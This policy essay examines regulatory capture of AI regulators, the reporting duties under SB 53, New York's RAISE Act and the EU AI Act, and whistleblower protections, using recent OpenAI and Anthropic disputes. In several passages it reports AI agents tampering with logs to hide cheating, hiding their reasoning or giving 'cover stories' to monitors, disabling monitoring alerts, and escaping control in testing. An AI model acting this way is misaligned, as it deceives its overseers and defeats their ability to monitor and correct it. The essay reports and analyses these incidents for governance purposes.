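*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep competitors out. It adds that many other groups whose incomes AI threatens, including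 lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would also put pressure on such a regulator. If lawyers persuaded officials to ban AI legal advice on flimsy safety grounds, the public would lose out much as it would if an AI company wrote its own safety rules.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for alleging capture. The accuser should state what the public interest required, in terms that others could disprove. They should then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move.

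Few allegations of regulatory capture come close to being proven. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He wrote that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal and that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted. An email in which an AI lobbyist claimed to control a regulator would have the same weakness, though it would be a strong reason to investigate.

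In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Carpenter warns that a match between a rule and an industry's wishes does not by itself prove capture, though other scholars have inferred capture from who gains. The industry and the public sometimes want the same thing. For example, drug makers and patients both benefit from rules that keep fake medicines off the market. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, noted that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a group that gained and had a lobbyist is almost certain to find one.

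The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the laws Congress has passed as one benchmark, so that capture would mean an industry had pulled an agency away from what Congress intended. This helps little with frontier AI at federal level, where Congress is still arguing about what the law should be, so for now people will apply their own benchmarks. Coglianese, in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, observes that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values and what they think would have happened otherwise. Someone who considers licences for AI models pointless may see a licensing law as favouring the large companies that can afford the paperwork, while someone who considers licences essential may think a voluntary code favours those same companies.

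Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation, or completely replaced both it and the agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If so, evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to fix a rule rather than repeal it.

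### Too much information

A company can gain control over a rule by giving officials more information than they can handle, which Wagner (2010) calls "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. She traces it to the US rulemaking procedure, which requires agencies to consider every comment they receive. Participants therefore have good reason to add technical points and almost no reason to leave any out. Wagner calls this lack of pressure to be brief and clear "filter failure". As the file grows, groups with less money and expertise stop keeping up, and the agency hears mainly from those with more.

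Information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and no company is trying to manipulate them. Carpenter and Moss, by contrast, define capture as requiring intent. An AI company that honestly answered a small agency's questions with 3,000 pages of test results might gain control over the outcome without meaning to. One of Wagner's proposed remedies is for judges to defer more readily to an agency when a balanced range of groups has vigorously examined its rule.

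### What commenters sent to US agencies

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in American AI policy. US agencies collect written comments on proposed rules and requests for information in public files called dockets. The researchers selected 40 dockets from 10 federal agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They collected 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. Removing near-identical comments from mass campaigns and files without usable text left 2,664 comments.

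Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model extracted the citations, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. To check its work, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citation material they had marked, and 80 to 82 per cent of what it extracted was correct. The researchers then sorted most of the roughly 26,500 citations with fixed rules, such as counting any .gov address as a government source. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched the web and proposed categories for 2,714 that the rules could not place. The researchers accepted the half rated high-confidence, and a manual check of 623 of those found three errors. Just over half of all the citations were to websites and about a fifth to research articles.

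Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. The model also accounted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of that length. The table shows how many citations other commenters included for each citation in a business comment.

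| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

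Some of these figures are imprecise. The true ratio for universities' research citations could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6 to 14.6. The statistical table behind the comparison by type of source covers all 2,664 comments but only 26 dockets, so some of the 40 dockets may have contributed no comments to the final sample.

About 42 per cent of the research citations were to preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review. After adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented often, Tran and colleagues found no clear difference in how much each type of commenter relied on preprints. Officials would miss much of the newest work on AI if they ignored preprints, but they would have little help in judging the quality of the ones they used.

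More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made 55 per cent of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. About 40 per cent of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses, although the paper's discussion says that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, compared with 39 per cent for universities. That comparison is based on only 117 citations by businesses, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further study.

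Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the claim that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their data show that businesses are not overwhelming agencies with references. But Wagner was worried about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. Businesses also submitted 709 of the comments in the sample, more than any other group. A company can submit a hundred pages of its own data without citing anyone. It can also leave the legal arguments to its trade association, which would fit the high number of legal citations in the associations' comments.

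The researchers also describe civil society groups as honest brokers, Pielke's term for advisers who widen the choice of policies, because these groups cite many kinds of source. The data are not enough to support this description. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies each comment supported, and a group can cite many kinds of source in favour of a single policy.

Nor did they measure lobbying, private meetings or the effect of comments on final rules. Many of the dockets have not led to any regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. Earlier research that they cite gives a mixed picture of how agencies use comments:

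- Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.
- In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Rachel Topazian and colleagues found that officials valued comments with data and technical recommendations.
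- Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change.

Love also found that agencies often cite comments they reject, especially from well-resourced groups. He thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. An agency may therefore cite a company throughout its explanation of a rule and still have rejected the company's requests. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the proposed rule, the company's requests and the final rule.

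### Influence outside the docket

Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no public record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss), thirteen mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned managing information. The experts' main fear was that industry would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. Because the interviews record what informed people suspect, they cannot establish how often companies succeed.

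The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a policy proposal by OpenAI specifies preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, far more fully than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress adopted only the finished parts, state rules could disappear before a working federal system replaced them.

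That would suit a company that wanted fewer rules, but there is also an innocent explanation. A lawyer can draft a preemption clause quickly, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of frontier models. In either case, legislators can protect themselves by delaying preemption until the federal tests and assessors exist. OpenAI's response to such a delay would be better evidence of its priorities than the proposal is.

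### Evidence that companies hold back or distort

Companies can also influence regulators by withholding information. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice that can hide or distort evidence of risk. The table gives a well-known example of each from tobacco or chemicals and a form it might take in AI.

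| What the company influences | Earlier case | Possible form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which research takes place, and how | From 1954, US tobacco companies funded a research programme that largely avoided the question of whether smoking causes disease | A developer never runs the test most likely to delay a release |
| Who sees the results | The US Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of withholding a 1981 finding that a chemical used to make Teflon had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby | A developer removes the worst findings from an incident report |
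| How far people trust the evidence | A tobacco company's memo from 1969 declared that "Doubt is our product" | A developer pays academics to attack an unwelcome study |
| Whether the company admits the risk | In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, though one company's lawyer had called it addictive in 1963 | Executives avoid writing down their own estimates of a risk |

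Regulators can use the typology to decide where to look, but it is not evidence that AI companies behave like tobacco companies. By the 1960s tobacco companies were disputing a danger that independent scientists had already established, whereas much of the scientific uncertainty about frontier AI is real. Several AI developers also publish alarming findings about their own models, which tobacco companies rarely did about cigarettes. The tobacco history is most useful as a warning about company records, because outsiders learnt much of what the companies had known only when lawsuits and leaks exposed internal documents, decades after the companies wrote them.

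Ezell and Bucknall list seven types of remedy: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity, outside risk assessments, narrower confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, wider legal privileges and compulsory experiments. Some of these could work against each other. For example, narrower confidentiality might discourage companies from running tests that could produce worrying results, unless those tests were compulsory. A carefully limited legal privilege might also help, if it let a company investigate its own mistakes without giving every plaintiff a ready-made case.

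### Does Amodei's call for regulation serve Anthropic?

Most accusations of capture concern companies that want weaker rules, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is accused of it for seeking stronger ones. On 30 November 2026 he published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks Congress for outside evaluators, powers to block dangerous models and a limit on how quickly developers may use new models to build better ones. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

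Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, sets out the critics' case that a law would benefit Anthropic. Anthropic says it already follows these principles voluntarily, so the law would add costs mainly for its competitors. A speed limit would also keep competitors from overtaking Anthropic, or give it time to catch up if it fell behind. Even a small advantage would be worth a great deal to a company that, according to Hot Air, has just listed its shares at a valuation of about US$1.5 trillion.

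Hot Air also argues that the outside evaluators would come from a small field with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. This is the most serious part of the critics' case, because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Evaluators who share Anthropic's assumptions about which risks matter could honestly report that Anthropic handles those risks best. If the government had no other experts, it would come to judge every developer by the assumptions of one. Hot Air goes too far when it says that all outside auditors are independent of Anthropic only in law, since the UK AI Security Institute, for example, is a government body.

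Another criticism is that industry proposals could burden smaller companies. Hot Air includes a claim that Anthropic has circulated sample legislation in Congress that sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ training calculations. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and the California and New York laws start at 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁵ could cover companies far behind the leaders, and the paperwork would be harder for them to handle. But the EU uses the same figure, so Anthropic may have copied an existing standard. Anyone with a copy of the draft could check whether it contains the figure and whether it exempts small companies.

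Amodei replies that Anthropic has never intended to burden smaller companies, and that the rules it has supported apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to block or deter the release of any model, including Anthropic's, that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It also calls for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they are funded. If enough of that funding came from governments, evaluators would depend less on Anthropic.

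Amodei can also point to what Anthropic has done at its own expense. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said that the company had kept a team studying how models work internally for about four years when the research had no commercial value, and had published all of it for others to use. This is fairly good evidence that the company's concern for safety is sincere, although such research also attracts talented staff. A more recent example is weaker evidence, Amodei's statement that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A critic quoted by Hot Air thinks the company missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Either explanation would account for the delay, so outsiders would need internal plans from before the announcement to choose between them.

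By Carpenter and Moss's standard, nobody can yet show that Anthropic has captured federal AI policy, because Congress has not adopted Amodei's proposals. Critics can at most accuse the company of trying to. The proposals could help both Anthropic and the public, in which case Amodei's motives would matter less than the text of the law.

Legislators could test those motives by drafting a bill that keeps the safety rules but removes Anthropic's likely advantages. The bill could bar evaluators who have taken money from Anthropic or its main investors, exempt smaller companies, and apply the speed limit first to whichever company is ahead, even if that is Anthropic. If Amodei mainly wants safety, Anthropic should lobby for this bill about as hard as for its own. Losing interest, or privately asking for changes that restore its advantages, would suggest that he mainly wants those advantages.

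The test would work best when the bill had a real chance of passing, since a company risks little by endorsing one it expects to fail. Legislators would also have to consider all of Anthropic's requests together, because it might have an honest reason to reject a single term. For example, it could fairly object that a strict ban on financial ties would leave too few qualified evaluators. If it proposed another way to keep evaluators independent, such as paying them from a public fund, that would count in its favour. The critics would have a much stronger case if every change it requested made the bill cheaper for Anthropic or more expensive for its rivals.

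## Legal duties to report, and protection for employees who speak

Witnesses, commenters and lobbyists choose what to tell officials, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish how they manage the gravest risks and to report certain incidents to an authority. These duties are most limited for models that a company uses only internally, so officials still depend on employees for much of what they learn about those models.

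### What developers must report

California's law is SB 53, which Newsom signed after his expert group reported. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. Developers may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show compliance with the act in another way.

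| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the fullest duties start at US$500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Those with general-purpose models on the EU market; the strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ calculations |
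| Public documents | Safety framework, and a report on each new model before release | The same | Summary of training data |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
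| Reports on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Safety framework; a detailed report only for models on the market |
| Largest fine | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws require developers to publish nearly the same information, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. They also define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same way. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over US$1 billion in damage. It also covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer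 to get around the developer's controls also counts, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than US$1 billion in damage. The clause on deception fits it best, since the agents interfered with logs to hide their cheating, but OpenAI could dispute whether this made a catastrophe more likely. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The EU code would probably have covered it, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate kind of incident and gives developers five days to report one.

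Reporting deadlines matter only for incidents that the law covers and the developer has noticed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. If the breach had counted as an incident, the RAISE deadline would have passed on 15 August, the EU code's on 17 August and California's on 27 August. But no deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI may not have known about the breach. The report would not have gone to Australia either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that California may share incident reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, a list that does not include foreign governments.

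OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) reports that, in a statement on 22 August, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Medicare breach fits that description well, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it at least ten days before the statement without telling Australia. The monitoring duty quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would be separate from a duty to tell the victim, which would arguably be more useful.

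An incident report can also be very short. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could meet these requirements in one page without mentioning when it first noticed the problem.

For a developer with a turnover of US$20 billion, the EU's fine of 3 per cent would be US$600 million, 200 times New York's maximum of US$3 million. California's US$1 million would have paid for less than two days of OpenAI's search through its own records in the autumn of 2026. If a large developer weighed only the fine against the cost of delaying a release, it might well choose the fine, but it would also have to consider its reputation and the chance of being fined for several violations.

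Anyone can check compliance with some of these duties, without an inspector, by comparing what a company promised to publish with what it published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's view that this may have broken SB 53. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and ZwillGen, another law firm, says the ban covers smaller frontier developers too. Outsiders can see when a document is missing, but they usually need someone inside the company to tell them that a published one is false.

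The European Commission can go further and demand information. It sent its first binding requests in August 2026. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It can ask for whatever it needs to assess whether a developer complies, even if it does not suspect a violation. A developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the act's main rules. This gives the Commission much more power than a senator whose letter a company can answer as it likes.

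### When officials need the facts in order to ask for them

Regulators, like people who sue AI companies, sometimes need information that only the company has in order to gain the right to demand it. Suppose a company trains a powerful model and uses it only to speed up its own research, so no customer complains about it and no outside researcher tests it. An official who wants to inspect the model must first show that the law covers it. That may depend on how much computing went into the model and what the company does with it, which only the company knows.

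*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this a circular problem and illustrates it with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require covered developers to give the US Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, but the department could not send a request to a company it did not know was covered. The bill would also ban companies from deploying a model that had not complied, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could break the law with an internal model for years, and the government might find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

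In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and it must renew the statement every two years. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement includes the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. The developers also share the cost of running the system. AI Law Wiki puts the penalty for failing to file at US$1,000 a day. The filings give the state a list of companies that have accepted they are covered by the law.

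California has no such register, so its officials have to work out which companies SB 53 covers. This is a fairly small weakness, because the fullest duties apply only to companies with more than US$500 million in revenue, and officials can easily identify companies like OpenAI and Google without a register. New York's list will help most with less obvious cases, such as a trading firm that trains a very large model for its own use.

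The more serious gap exists in both states. The register lists developers, not models, so an official can know a great deal about Anthropic without knowing that a particular model exists. The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the threshold for the strictest duties. A developer may be able to predict this before training ends, since it plans the computing in advance.

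It is less clear whether the EU's rules apply to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper think that most internal models in practical use would be covered. They cite a passage in the act's preamble under which a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use. If they are right, the developer would seem to owe the detailed report that the code requires for models on the market, although they say elsewhere that regulators would mostly see only a general framework. The same passage exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that automated research is such a process, and the Commission could reply that the research is essential because it produces the developer's next product.

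SB 53 and RAISE mention internal use, but they let companies decide what important terms mean. Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Developers also decide which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it does not have to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. Even then, the state receives the company's summary and not the test results behind it.

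A state may get little information even when it knows whom to ask. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

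These are one side's allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major developer had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The figure of 80 may be the most useful result so far, because it gives Bonta a definite set of incidents to ask about, and a judge can more easily order a company to produce records of known incidents than to reveal anything worrying it may have.

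### Why employees keep quiet

Employees can tell officials that a model or an incident exists, but they can face serious consequences for doing so. Their contracts usually forbid them to disclose confidential information, which at an AI company covers almost everything they learn at work. US trade secrets law protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who is alarmed by a danger but does not suspect a violation has no such protection, and may not know how serious the danger must be before the law treats it as a violation.

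Shares add to the pressure on employees to stay silent. Employees lose their unvested shares if they are dismissed or resign, and those at an unlisted company can usually sell even vested shares only when the company permits it. A former employee may therefore depend on the company's goodwill for years. Dismissal is especially frightening for researchers on US work visas, many of whom have about 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they may all refuse to hire a researcher with a reputation for leaking.

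These pressures restrict facts more than opinions. Before OpenAI dismissed him in the autumn of 2026, the researcher Tomek Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes this post and one by Korbak's colleague Jasmine Wang, who said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier companies. So a regulator can easily learn that many employees are worried, but will find it much harder to learn which test worried them, which is what an official could check.

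### What the whistleblower laws cover

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act |
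| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer and the authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal agencies and Congress |

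SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these employees and to update them every month on what the company has done about their reports. If an employee shows in court that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in RAISE, but a general New York labour law covers reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

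Most of these protections apply only when an employee reports a violation of the law or a very large danger. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower rules were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework commits the developer to two weeks of testing and a manager allows two days, an employee can report a violation, but she probably cannot if the framework requires only "appropriate" testing. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little, and a regulator should keep this in mind when reading a vague framework.

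The Medicare breach shows what reporting duties and employee protections still don't cover. An OpenAI employee who learnt of it on 12 August might have thought Australia should know. But no one had died, the breach of a statistics portal was unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk, and the law did not clearly require OpenAI to report it to anyone. If she had emailed Services Australia, SB 53 would not have protected her, because it does not cover reports to foreign governments. Another law might have given her some protection, but few people would risk their careers without knowing that it would.

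The proposed federal act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help in more cases because it covers an employer's failure to deal with a danger even when no law has been broken. It would also protect people who give information to Congress, so a current employee could brief a committee with less fear. The EU directive goes further in one way, since it sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But most people who build frontier models work in the United States, where they could rarely rely on it.

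US law also protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled shareholders, and Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq. If the company told investors that a model was under control and its staff knew otherwise, they could report that to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The law mainly protects investors, but the evidence in such a report would also interest a safety regulator.

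### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company had told him verbally, without giving details, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

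The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. They said they had acted within the company's working norms and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about one of OpenAI's models, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They worried most that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

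OpenAI replied the next day that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Khushi, in *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, quotes the company's statement that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI did not say publicly what this further breach was. It said that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

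The public cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reasons not to describe a leak, because describing it could reveal the secret or defame someone. But OpenAI could have given the researchers its reasons in writing, and Korbak says it did not. OpenAI has its investigation file, and METR has its half of the correspondence with Korbak. An official with access to both could probably find out in a few days whether Korbak had shared something that METR was not supposed to see.

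SB 53 might not help the researchers much. Their work on safety could well make them covered employees, and the warnings Korbak says he gave inside the company for months could count as protected disclosures if they concerned a serious enough danger. But METR is a private organisation, so the law does not protect conversations with it. If OpenAI proved that it dismissed him only because of those conversations, it could win even if everything he told METR was true and important.

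This is a serious weakness, because governments increasingly rely on outside investigators, whose work depends on staff who will talk to them. The three cases may also influence people who never meet an investigator. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the claim that the dismissals had discouraged open discussion, though outsiders cannot measure that effect. In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. For an employee who remembers both episodes and is unsure what she is allowed to say, silence is the safest choice, even if she does not believe that OpenAI punishes critics.

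### What anonymous sources can establish

Many employees who want to warn the public without losing their jobs speak to journalists anonymously. On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

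Two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind, but the strength of their evidence depends on how they learned what they claim. In the earlier example, a witness's agreement doubles the odds that a claim is true. Twenty-four independent witnesses of that quality would turn even odds into about 17 million to one. If all 24 had heard the claim from the same colleague, the odds would be only two to one. Readers of the article cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, because they do not know how many of the sources ran a test themselves, how many work at each company, or whether any had a personal reason to complain.

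Anonymity also removes most of the details that someone could check. The report does not specify which models hid their reasoning, in which tests, or how often, perhaps because such details would have revealed who was talking. An official therefore cannot ask either company for a particular record. The warning emails that OpenAI employees sent to executives were stronger evidence, because a regulator could demand the originals.

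OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both replies describe policy, so they neither confirm nor refute what the sources said about the tests.

Some of OpenAI's own publications support the sources. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites an OpenAI report from early October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This evidence makes the general picture in the Axios report fairly credible, but it does not establish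 the stronger claim that some models are impossible to control.

Senators reacted within a day or so. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Mark Kelly, a Democrat, demanded safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, while Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Kelly's demand is easier to justify on this evidence, since examiners could find out whether the sources were right. Greg Casar, a House Democrat, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Few employees would risk testifying at a televised hearing, but a committee could interview them in private, confirm where they worked and ask which tests they had seen. It could then request the records of a whole month's tests, so that the request did not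 expose a source.

The Axios report also makes the gaps in the reporting laws more urgent. Some people in these debates want companies to keep their most powerful models in-house permanently. That might protect the public from misuse, but SB 53 and RAISE require a public report only before a company gives a model to others. A model kept in-house would appear, at most, in its developer's confidential summary.

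### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. An incident report may describe an unrepaired security hole. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare breach the day it found them, other intruders could have used the same route. Kwon and Casper add that a company's best internal model is an attractive target for thieves, including foreign governments, and that a public list of such models and their safeguards would help those thieves. Developers have also spent heavily on their training methods and tests, and a competitor could learn a lot from a detailed evaluation.

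These are mostly arguments against publication, and the laws already allow confidential reporting. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. It also lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator or court can therefore examine the original later, which would be impossible if the company had never written the passage down.

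Confidential reports still create a security risk, because an office that collects reports of every developer's worst incidents becomes a target too. Regulators would need secure premises and staff who understand the material. Other industries have managed this. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. Kwon and Casper suggest extending California's confidential summaries to include the underlying test data and methods. Developers would already have these, so the extra work would fall mainly on the officials who read them.

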